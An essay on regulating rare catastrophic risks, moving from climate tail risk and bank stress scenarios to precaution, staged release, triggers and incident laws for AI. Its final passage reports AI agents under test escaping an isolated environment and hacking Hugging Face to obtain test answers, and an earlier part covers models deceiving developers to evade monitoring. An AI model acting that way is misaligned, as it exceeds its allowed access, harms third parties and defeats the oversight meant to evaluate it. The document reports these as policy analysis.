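When $b$ is less than $a$, the sum levels off as the ceiling rises, here at 3. When $b$ is at least $a$, the sum keeps growing as the ceiling rises, and it is infinite without a ceiling. In the last row, damage ten times as large is 1,000 times rarer but 10,000 times as bad, so more extreme disasters add more to the sum.

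Weitzman made stronger assumptions. In his model, the value of extra income grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Badness therefore eventually grows faster than any power of the damage, so any tail of the form $x^{-a}$ is fat enough to make the sum infinite.

The fat tail in Weitzman's argument comes from ignorance as much as from the climate. If a quantity follows a bell curve but an analyst has to estimate its spread from $n$ observations, the forecast for the next value has a tail that falls roughly as $x^{-(n-1)}$, because the true spread might be larger than the estimate. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the forecast a bell curve. From studies available at the time, Weitzman estimated about a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 7°C of warming, and about a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

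### Nordhaus's reply

The Yale economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability curve matters a great deal, but he argued in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The infinity depends on how people would value income when they have almost none, and no one has data on that. Taken literally, the same assumptions imply that society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce a tiny risk of extinction from something like an asteroid. People don't behave that way, and few would want their governments to.

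Nordhaus also objected that if the climate turned out to be extremely sensitive, people would notice and cut emissions faster. In his economic model, a catastrophe required a very sensitive climate, very steep damage, and a failure to act on either. This argument is weaker for hazards with long delays. Scientists discovered the ozone hole 11 years after the ozone hypothesis was proposed, and the chemicals already in the air by then will remain there for much of this century.

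Nordhaus is right that the expected harm is finite, because losses have a ceiling, if only because there are finitely many people and things to lose. Weitzman accepted that some ceiling was necessary, but his more durable point is that the estimate depends on where it is set. In the last row of the table, raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the expected harm by ten, and no observation shows where the ceiling belongs. A cost-benefit study of such a hazard can therefore produce a precise number that mainly reflects the analyst's choice of ceiling.

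Later research has made his figures somewhat less persuasive. In 2021 the IPCC put the chance of more than 5°C of warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide at around 5% or less. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing between dangers, because if expected harm were infinite for climate change, it could equally be infinite for a risky cure, such as spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. His argument is still a good reason to ask how much a limit would reduce the chance of the worst outcomes, and to report that separately from the average.

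### Climate scenarios for banks

Central banks have to estimate climate damage to know what it would do to lenders. Most of them take their numbers from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors that publishes shared scenarios. The fifth edition of its long-term scenarios, from November 2024, has seven. In one, governments reach net zero emissions by 2050 with early and rising carbon prices, which hurts owners of coal plants and oil fields. In another, governments keep their current policies, so those owners do well for longer, but floods, heat and drought do more damage.

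A chain of models is used to estimate how a climate scenario would affect a bank's balance sheet. One model estimates the emissions that would result from a set of policies, and another estimates the warming those emissions would cause. A damage function then converts the warming into lost output for each country. Economic models use those losses to project growth and interest rates, and the bank uses the projections to estimate how many of its borrowers would default.

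An error in the damage function leads to an error in any estimate of bank losses based on it. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of loans, loses 40% of each loan that defaults, and expects each 1% of lost output to push another 0.1% of its loans into default each year. The bank would lose an extra $400 million a year if climate damage lowered output by 5%, and an extra $1.2 billion a year if it lowered output by 15%.

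Supervisors have mostly used these scenarios to explore climate risks, unlike the stress tests they use to set banks' capital requirements. The Bank of England's exercise of 2021–22 suggested that climate losses could reduce the annual profits of large banks and insurers by 10% to 15% on average. The Fed ran a pilot with six banks in 2023, but neither exercise led directly to a capital requirement.

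### The retraction of the Kotz study

The NGFS took the damage function for the fifth edition of its scenarios from *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* in April 2024. They compared weather and economic growth in about 1,600 regions over 40 years. Their headline finding was that the world was already committed to a 19% income loss by 2050, whatever happened to emissions, according to the press release quoted in The Honest Broker's *Too Big to Fail* (2025). With the new damage function, the physical losses in the NGFS scenarios became several times larger than in the previous edition.

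*Nature* published two critiques of the result in August 2025. In one, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang found that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data for 1995 to 1999 contained wild swings that were almost certainly errors. Leaving the country out reduced the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% of world output to 23%. This is the same test as removing the largest accident from a loss record and recalculating the average.

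Christof Schötz, also at PIK, objected that the study had treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. Droughts and recessions cross provincial borders, so the study had overestimated its effective sample size and understated its uncertainty.

The PIK team corrected the Uzbek data and allowed for the correlation. Their central estimate for 2050 fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range around it widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that *Nature* considered the changes too substantial for a correction. The three researchers withdrew the paper on 3 December 2025 and said they would submit a new version. They told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms (*Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change*, 2025). By then other papers had cited theirs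 168 times.

The same day, NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind when interpreting the scenarios. It added that the scenarios are not forecasts, and that the retraction did not affect results that leave out the study's loss estimates, including all of the NGFS's short-term scenarios.

The NGFS adopted the study only seven months after it became public. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of climate economics, complains in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025) that *Nature* had known of serious flaws for more than 18 months before the retraction. If so, the journal knew several months before the NGFS published its scenarios, and the central banks had no way to find out.

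Institutions sometimes have to rely on a new study, but the larger weakness was that so many relied on the same one. If 20 supervisors test their banks with the same damage function and all find large losses, their agreement is only one piece of evidence, however different the banks are. Barr's term "model monoculture" describes the same danger in ordinary stress tests. The NGFS's previous damage function also came from a paper that Wenz had co-written, so comparing the old edition with the new one was not a fully independent check. Running each scenario with three or four damage functions from separate teams would have taken little extra work and shown immediately that the Potsdam estimate was unusually high.

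The damage was limited because supervisors had not tied capital to the results and outside researchers found the errors within two years. This can fairly be counted as trial and error working. The retraction does not mean that climate change will cost little. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that the threat remains despite the dispute over the right figure, and a range of 6% to 31% supports that, at least until the revised paper has been reviewed.

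American regulators had left the NGFS and scrapped their climate-risk guidance before the study was retracted, so the retraction cannot have caused either decision. The Fed announced its withdrawal on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office, saying that the group's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, followed within weeks. In October 2025 the three agencies scrapped their guidance on how banks with more than $100 billion in assets should manage climate risk.

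Elsewhere the network has held together. *NGFS widens nature risk research as central banks grapple with biodiversity threats* (De Meulemeester, 2026) describes a coalition of 150 central banks that is recruiting scientists to help it model the loss of nature too. Interest has faded at some institutions that are not regulators. *World Bank, IMF sideline climate at Bangkok meetings* (Walker and Costa, 2026) reports that the two institutions barely mentioned climate at their annual meetings in October 2026.

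The largest American banks therefore no longer face a federal climate exercise. If many of them hold mortgages on the same stretch of coast, the Fed would have to discover that shared exposure through the ordinary stress test, which looks about two years ahead.

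## Deciding when to act before harm occurs

Governments agreed to limit CFCs before anyone could trace a single case of skin cancer to them. That turned out well, but early action against a hazard that proves minor wastes money and can stop people from finding something better. A regulator who cannot learn enough from past accidents has four options, and can combine them:

- Wait, and fix the causes of harm as reports come in.
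- Allow a staged release, so that only a small part of the population faces the hazard at first.
- Set a trigger, which is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act.
- Restrict the activity now, by banning it, capping it or requiring a safeguard.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known defence of learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He begins with two ways to manage risk, "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*). Under trial without error, nobody may try anything new until they have shown it is safe. Wildavsky thinks this usually makes people less safe.

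Regulators can test only for dangers they have thought of. When CFCs went on sale around 1930, they replaced poisonous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so they would have passed any safety test that a chemist of the time was likely to devise. People discovered the danger to the ozone layer only after decades of use, which shows how slow trial and error can be.

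Wildavsky also values resilience, the capacity to recover from harm that nobody predicted. Money spent on preventing one disaster is wasted if a different one happens, whereas wealth, hospitals and skilled engineers help with many kinds. Bank capital similarly absorbs losses from many causes. People also get better at recovering by dealing with small failures, and they lose that practice if a rule prevents every failure.

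Finally, banning a new product removes its benefits, which may include safety. Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, summarises his example of a chemical that is slightly toxic but has long been used. If a regulator bans it, manufacturers may switch to one nobody knows much about. Requiring everyone to follow the "safest" current practice has a similar drawback, because it stops anyone from trying a safer one.

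Delay can do a lot of harm. Suppose a new heart drug would save 5,000 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 20,000 people before doctors noticed. Two more years of trials would find the defect if it existed. The trials would prevent 1,000 deaths on average, but the delay would cause about 9,500. If the drug treated hay fever instead, the delay would cause no deaths and the trials would clearly be worth running.

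Trial and error works only if people can survive the errors. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a society so fragile that one slight error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people in such a society would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

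Wildavsky did not think that nuclear power had failed this condition. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his earlier article, which argued that "no risk is the highest risk of all". He was right about that accident, which injured nobody and taught a lesson that operators of other plants applied within a year. But somebody has to judge before a trial begins whether an error would be survivable, so even trial and error requires some anticipation.

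### Wiener on harms that come too late to learn from

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that the best reason for precaution is the inability to learn from experience. A new headache pill and a new way of altering viruses may be equally uncertain, but doctors can test the pill on a few thousand volunteers and withdraw it if it proves harmful. If an altered virus escaped and caused a pandemic, people would learn of the danger too late to prevent the harm. Precaution is often justified by uncertainty instead, but uncertainty alone would justify restricting almost everything new, including most precautions.

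Wiener gives several reasons why governments neglect rare catastrophes. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and for these dangers they have none. They feel less concern per victim as the number of victims grows. The threat of punishment is also weak, because the institution responsible may not survive to be punished, or may expect a bailout. The public often worries more than experts do about familiar risks, but Wiener expects it to worry less than they do about very rare catastrophes, so a regulator cannot count on public pressure.

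Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, limits the argument to extreme catastrophes that could end civilisation or all life. He thinks societies can handle local and regional disasters by combining prevention with learning. Most of the systemic harms that worry bank supervisors are of this smaller kind, since countries recover from banking crises. But a country that has a banking crisis every 35 years can learn from perhaps two in a lifetime, each enormously expensive, so his argument still applies to these crises in a weaker form.

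A precaution can also create a catastrophic risk of its own. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, considers what would happen if reactors as badly designed and run as Chernobyl's replaced every American coal-fired power station. It uses an estimate that Chernobyl will kill about 4,000 people in total, whereas pollution from American coal power killed about 13,200 in 2010 alone. Three Chernobyls that year would therefore have killed fewer people than coal did. This comparison doesn't justify bad reactors, because it leaves out the land that people would have had to abandon. But it does show that a government that closes nuclear plants and burns more coal instead may cause more deaths than it prevents.

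Wiener wants regulators to look for options that reduce both risks at once. Early airbags saved adults but killed some children. Putting children in the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the passenger protected both groups. A larger hazard may have no such option, but it is worth looking for one before accepting a tradeoff between the risks.

Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, adds that the number of imaginable disasters grows as one considers less likely ones. A government that took precautions against all of them would run out of money, so it still has to estimate probabilities, however roughly.

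### Paying to keep options open

Another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein, treats irreversible harm as a reason to pay for flexibility. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he compares this to buying a financial option, where the buyer pays a small amount now for the right to decide later, when more will be known.

Suppose a company wants to release a modified insect that controls a crop pest. There is a 90% chance that it is harmless and worth $4 billion to farmers, and a 10% chance that it will do $30 billion of damage. Nobody could recall it. Releasing it now is worth, in billions of dollars,

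$$0.9\times 4 - 0.1\times 30 = 0.6$$

A two-year study would show whether the insect is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit to $3.5 billion. The government would release the insect only if it were harmless, which has a probability of 0.9. Studying first is therefore worth $0.9\times 3.5$, or about $3.2 billion, which makes it well worth the delay.

Now suppose the company could recall a harmful insect after only $3 billion of damage. Releasing the insect now would be worth $3.6 billion minus $0.3 billion, or $3.3 billion, slightly more than studying it first. The chance of harm is the same in both versions, but the study is worthwhile in the first because the release cannot be undone.

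Delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to learn. If no study could tell a harmful insect from a harmless one, the government would pay for two years of waiting and then face the same choice. Sunstein also recognises that both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. A country that closes an industry as a precaution may never get the factories or the skilled workers back.

When the harm is already under way, keeping options open may mean restricting the activity immediately. *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017) cites Sunstein's point that a government facing irreversible harm may need to act first and study afterwards. Governments were in roughly this position with CFCs, because the chemicals released during each year of study would stay in the air for decades.

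### A safeguard against a $500 billion loss

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a $500 billion loss. If $p$ is that chance without the safeguard, the average saving in billions of dollars a year is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times p\times 500 = 250p$$

The safeguard breaks even if the chance of harm is 0.4%. At 1%, it saves $2.5 billion a year on average, well above its cost. At 0.1%, it saves $0.25 billion, only a quarter of its cost.

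There has been no such loss in the past 30 years. That would happen 74% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, and 97% of the time if it were 0.1%. A regulator who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the higher figure a probability of

$$\frac{0.74}{0.74+0.97}\approx 43\%$$

So three decades of quiet years have lowered the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 43%. The safeguard is worth buying as long as that probability is above one-third, so the quiet years would change the decision only for someone who had started between 33% and 40%. A regulator who started at 50% would need 77 quiet years before dropping the safeguard.

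At 43%, the average saving is about $1.2 billion a year, slightly more than the safeguard costs, so the regulator should buy it. That margin depends on several guesses. If the safeguard reduced the chance of the loss by a tenth instead of a half, it would save only about $0.24 billion a year and wouldn't be worth buying. If losing $500 billion at once would also stop payments or bring down a government, the total harm would exceed $500 billion and the case for the safeguard would be stronger. The safeguard could also create a new risk, as Wiener warns. A 0.2% yearly chance of some other $500 billion loss would add $1 billion a year to its cost, bringing the total to $2 billion. The regulator should then turn it down at 43%, although it would still be worth buying if the higher figure were certain.

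### Evidence that could settle it

A log of near misses could show much faster whether the yearly chance of a loss is 1% or 0.1%. Suppose engineers know that every such loss starts with a particular fault, and that about one fault in 20 causes the loss. A 1% yearly chance then implies a fault about every five years, or six in 30 years. A 0.1% chance implies one about every 50 years, or 0.6 in 30 years.

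If the log contains five faults, the regulator should buy the safeguard, because that result is about 450 times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one. If it contains none, the regulator should not buy it, because that result is about 220 times as likely under the lower figure. Two faults would be weak evidence either way. The absence of losses over the same 30 years is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one.

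This assumes that the uncertainty is about how often faults occur. Suppose instead that engineers know a fault occurs every five years but don't know whether the backup system fails once in 20 attempts or once in 200. Then they should test the backup. Sixty tests might take a few weeks, and getting no failures would be 16 times as likely if the rate were one in 200 than if it were one in 20. But tests of ordinary failures would miss a flood that disabled everything, so the regulator also needs the maps and inventories that reveal common causes of failure.

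With perfect information, the regulator would buy the safeguard only when it was needed, which would save an average of about $425 million a year compared with buying it regardless. A $50 million study with a fair chance of settling whether the safeguard is needed would therefore be worth its cost. The safeguard can stay in place during the study if the government can cancel it later. If the safeguard required $20 billion of construction up front, there would be a better case for finishing the study first.

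### How staged release creates a sample

Some hazards have no record at all, so a regulator has to create one. Staged release does this while limiting how many people get hurt. In one version, which Wiener calls adaptive licensing, a regulator learns from how a new drug or vehicle performs in each phase before letting more people use it.

Suppose $n$ people have used a product and none has come to harm. By the rule of three, the chance of harm could still be as high as $3/n$. If the next stage has $k$ times as many people, the number harmed could be as high as

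$$kn\times\frac{3}{n} = 3k$$

If each stage is ten times as large as the last, up to about 30 people could be harmed in the next one, whether it has 1,000 people or ten million. If each stage is only twice as large, up to about six could be harmed. Growing from 100 users to ten million takes five tenfold steps or 17 doublings. At three months per step, the tenfold steps take 15 months and the doublings take a little over four years. The regulator can therefore choose how much harm to risk at each step and see how much time the extra caution adds.

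The formula assumes that harms are independent, that they appear before the stage ends, and that the product's first users face the same dangers as later ones. Staged release can miss a serious harm when any of these assumptions fails.

Some harms depend on scale. Suppose a fault can spread between computers that run the same program. Each computer exchanges files with 20 others, and each of those that runs the program has a 10% chance of catching the fault. If a share $s$ of all computers run it, each failure causes an average of $2s$ more. In a pilot with 1% of computers, a single failure leads to an average total of 1.02 failures, including the first, so the engineers would barely notice any spread. At 45%, the average total is ten. Above 50%, the chain can keep growing until it reaches most of the computers.

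A better pilot would give the program to every computer in one town. Any spread would then be visible immediately, and most of the damage would stay in that town. Engineers could also measure the 10% directly in a laboratory and calculate the rest.

Each stage of a staged release has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. The cancers that diethylstilbestrol caused in patients' daughters took 15 years or more to appear, so five stages of adequate length would have taken at least 75 years. With a delay that long, staged release is almost the same as a ban, and the regulator has to rely on laboratory and animal studies.

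A small pilot may go without attacks even if the product has an exploitable flaw. A criminal has little reason to spend months looking for a flaw in a product with 1,000 users, and one who finds a flaw may wait until there are ten million. Developers can pay skilled people to attack the product before each expansion, though they may miss flaws that a determined criminal would find. The 1970 corn blight was a similar case in nature, in which a fungus spread widely after most US corn had come to share the same genetic weakness.

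It may also be too late for anyone to stop the release. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the dilemma now named after him. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but people don't know its effects. By the time they do, companies and customers depend on it and resist control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators have done better than this dilemma suggests. Many new technologies do harm through familiar means, such as smoke or toxic waste, so scientists can predict the harm without understanding the whole technology. Regulators were late to control these harms but generally caught up. The article counts this as success only where nature doesn't collapse suddenly before they do.

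It expects more trouble with newly discovered ways of causing harm, harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and technologies with very broad uses. In these cases, a permit that expires at the end of each stage is safer than one that lasts until a regulator revokes it. The company then has to produce evidence to continue, and a regulator under pressure can stop the expansion by letting the permit expire.

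### Setting a trigger

A trigger is useful when acting now seems premature but people may be slow to act later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's argument that when nobody is sure how many fish a sea can supply, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, and boats catch too many. If the parties agree on the number that triggers action before they know whom it will hurt, that pressure has less influence.

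A working trigger has to specify what to measure, what level requires action, who must act, what they must do and by when. American banking has had one since 1991. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded with a law that normally requires regulators to close a bank within 90 days of its capital falling to 2% of its assets.

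The law reduced supervisors' freedom to delay, but a trigger works only if the measurement behind it is good. The official capital ratio did not reveal the trouble at either Washington Mutual or Silicon Valley Bank.

Choosing the trigger level means weighing false alarms against misses. Suppose the regulator now starts the first log of the faults that can lead to the $500 billion loss. The table gives the chance that a trigger will go off within ten years.

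| Faults needed to set off the trigger | If the yearly chance of the loss is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 18% |
| Two | 59% | 2% |
| Three | 32% | 0.1% |

Waiting for three faults before acting almost eliminates false alarms but misses the dangerous case two times out of three. A miss forgoes $1.5 billion a year in savings, while a false alarm costs $0.75 billion a year for a safeguard that isn't worth it. If the dangerous case is as likely as not, these mistakes cost an average of $0.17 billion a year when regulators act after one fault and $0.31 billion when they wait for two. Acting on the first fault is therefore better, even though a single fault may look like bad luck.

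Waiting for the trigger leaves the country unprotected. If the yearly chance of the full loss is 1%, there is a 10% chance of it happening during those ten years. The regulator can instead reverse the trigger by buying the safeguard now and dropping it after ten years without a fault. That would correctly end an unnecessary safeguard 82% of the time and wrongly end a necessary one 14% of the time. It works only if the safeguard doesn't prevent the faults themselves, because otherwise the safeguard could be the reason there were none.

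### What follows a crisis

Governments often act on a hazard only after a disaster, and their response may have little to do with its cause. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to stricter standards and stronger incentives.

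Some crises change very little. The book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, suggests mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples. Reform can also come without a crisis, as it did in 1990 when Congress set up a programme to reduce acid rain. The editors deliberately chose crises that had led to some change, so the book is good evidence about how reform happens but cannot show how often it follows a crisis.

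According to *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), significant reform is more likely if officials already have a reform that opponents had blocked, if the harm is severe and has obvious victims and villains, and if people think the same thing could happen to them. A series of similar crises also helps, because each one gives officials a chance to improve their ideas. Even then, the process often takes a decade or more.

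The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Federally regulated offshore operations had spilled only about 121,000 barrels in the previous 35 years. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama had said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills", which was a fair reading of that record.

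The most dramatic response to the spill was to break up the Minerals Management Service, the agency that leased offshore land, regulated drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of *Policy Shock*, Carrigan finds that splitting the agency into three had little effect on how its staff worked together. People had proposed reorganising it before the spill, but mainly to improve revenue collection, and most of those plans would have merged functions. The government had created the agency in 1982 by combining functions, in response to a scandal over uncollected revenue.

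Public attention faded quickly after the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010, before the spill, and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was approaching its usual level. In March 2010, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who did the opposite by 15 percentage points. A year later, the gap had grown to 18 points. Congress held 13 hearings on offshore regulation in 2010 and three in 2012.

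Carrigan sees some value in a symbolic reform under these conditions because it satisfies the demand for action without committing the country to rules that voters will soon regret. That is a reasonable defence when the alarm is exaggerated. But when a disaster has revealed a real danger, delaying stronger rules gives people time to forget it, and the symbolic reform may lead them to think someone has dealt with the problem.

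After the spill, a new rule required offshore companies to have a system for finding and managing safety hazards. The agency had worked on the idea with the oil industry since the early 1990s and had begun drafting a rule in 2006, but the requirement took effect only in October 2010. By contrast, the agency hurriedly issued a safety directive that June without the required public comment, and a court struck it down for that reason. By then, an emergency rule had replaced much of the directive.

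### Preparing to learn from the next crisis

The Gulf spill suggests that a regulator has a few months after a disaster in which a difficult reform can pass. Drafting a rule, estimating its costs and hearing objections takes years, so most of that work has to happen beforehand. The American drug law of 1938, for example, began as a bill that had been stuck in Congress. Officials can update a draft after each near miss and publish it, which gives opponents time to find its mistakes.

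A reform prepared before a disaster can be the wrong response to it. Its supporters will be tempted to present any disaster as proof that they were right, so someone else should establish the cause. Balleisen suggests a permanent, independent body modeled on the NTSB or the Dutch Safety Board, with legal powers to investigate, enough money, and a duty to check whether anyone follows its recommendations. After Deepwater Horizon, the government set up several inquiries but decided to break up the regulator about a month after the explosion, before the main inquiry could report.

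After 2008, the economist Andrew Lo and his co-authors proposed an NTSB for finance. Institutional Investor's *A Time for New Regulatory Thinking* reports that Lo remembers a lot of positive reaction, but Congress did not create one. The NTSB is valuable partly because it separated from the Department of Transportation in 1974 and writes no rules, so it can criticise the regulators that do.

Investigators can still focus too much on the last disaster. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) argues that where regulation is mature, all catastrophic failures are new, because investigators have already learned everything needed to prevent the old ones. On this view, regulators learned from the savings and loan crisis how to prevent another one. The claim is too strong, since the crew at Three Mile Island repeated a mistake made at Davis-Besse. But it gives investigators a good reason to ask which other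 industries have the same weakness, as well as how to prevent a repeat of the accident.

Triggers help because they still bind officials after public attention has faded. For example, an inquiry could recommend that a second failure of a certain valve design anywhere in the industry automatically stops its use until engineers have examined it. Officials could then act without waiting for another disaster to revive the debate.

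Reviews should be able to relax rules as well as tighten them. A government that legislates soon after a crisis is bound to make some mistakes, and the Yale law professor Roberta Romano has argued that financial laws passed then should expire unless Congress renews them. Wiener favours designing rules from the start to collect data and reviewing them every five or ten years. The ozone treaty's scheduled reviews mostly tightened its limits, but the same procedure could remove a rule that proved useless or harmful. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* adds that a review needs a route to a decision, because a report that changes nothing is only symbolic.

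Frequent reviews have drawbacks. Someone has to collect the data, and companies may put off investments if the rules could change. *The International Risk Governance Council*, a history of an organisation that promotes such reviews, concludes that the best interval varies by case. A rule about software might need review every year, while one about dams could wait ten years.

Reviews can also weaken a rule when it matters most. A 2025 central-bank speech published by the BIS links the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis and the 2008 crisis to earlier weakening of regulation. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, about 95% of five-year reviews will find that none has happened since the previous review. A reviewer who treated the absence of a disaster as proof of safety would almost always recommend relaxing the rule.

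For rare disasters, reviewers should therefore need better evidence than a period without disasters before they relax a rule. They might require a decline in precursor events without a decline in inspections, a successful test of the backup systems, or proof that the hazardous activity has shrunk. If no review takes place, a rule against small, frequent harms can safely lapse, because accident reports will soon show whether it is still needed. But a rule against a rare systemic harm should stay in force until someone has made the case for removing it.

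## Applying these methods to AI

An AI model can cause both isolated and correlated harms. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users makes many small, unrelated mistakes, and a regulator can learn from those by investigating them after they happen. But all those users depend on the same model, so a flaw in it could affect them all within a day.

### Which AI harms leave a useful record

Accident records work best for AI with a narrow job. Waymo can count its cars' crashes and miles. A hospital that uses software to look for tumours can compare the software's results with what doctors find later. In both cases the harms are mostly separate, somebody notices them, and the operator knows how much it has used the system.

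Incident records are much worse for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on press reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But people also used AI far more in 2024, and journalists paid it more attention, so nobody can tell from the count whether an hour of use became more dangerous.

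A longer record would not help much with faults that reach every copy of a model. As with CrowdStrike's updates, each release is closer to one trial than to millions. After ten releases without such a fault, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one in the next release is still about 26%. That bound also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but developers release new models largely because the new models can do new things.

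### Shared errors and shared suppliers

Using models from several companies gives some protection if the models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on exam questions and on screening job applicants. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas 33% would be expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and that models grading each other's answers favoured models similar to themselves.

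Shared errors weaken any safeguard in which one model checks another. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they do so on 3.3% of all questions, about ten times as often as before. Comparing their answers would not reveal these mistakes.

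Some of this agreement may come from errors in the exams themselves. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain errors. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer would both be marked wrong. This would affect the best models most, because they make few real mistakes. The evidence for shared errors is still fairly strong, but nobody has shown that models share rare, dangerous failures to the same degree.

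Businesses also buy language models mostly from a few suppliers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. On these figures, two dollars of this spending picked at random have about a 28% chance of going to the same supplier.

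Rival suppliers can also depend on the same company. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A business that paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both at once.

### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

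- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
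- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Both states require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

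The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
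| Computing power used in training | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Normally over $10^{25}$ |
| Theft of weights | Only if it leads to death or injury | Only if it leads to death or injury | Yes |
| Cyberattack by a model that injures nobody | Only with damage over $1 billion, or if it meets the deception test | Same as California | Yes, if serious |
| Near misses | No | No | Only as background to a serious incident |
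| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

A threshold based on computing power can also miss dangerous models. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the state laws.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum fines by 90% before the law took effect, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. These are small sums for the companies the laws regulate most heavily, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. More usefully, New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

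### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent, a program that can carry out a long task by itself, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safety filters off and the models confined to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call this the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public.

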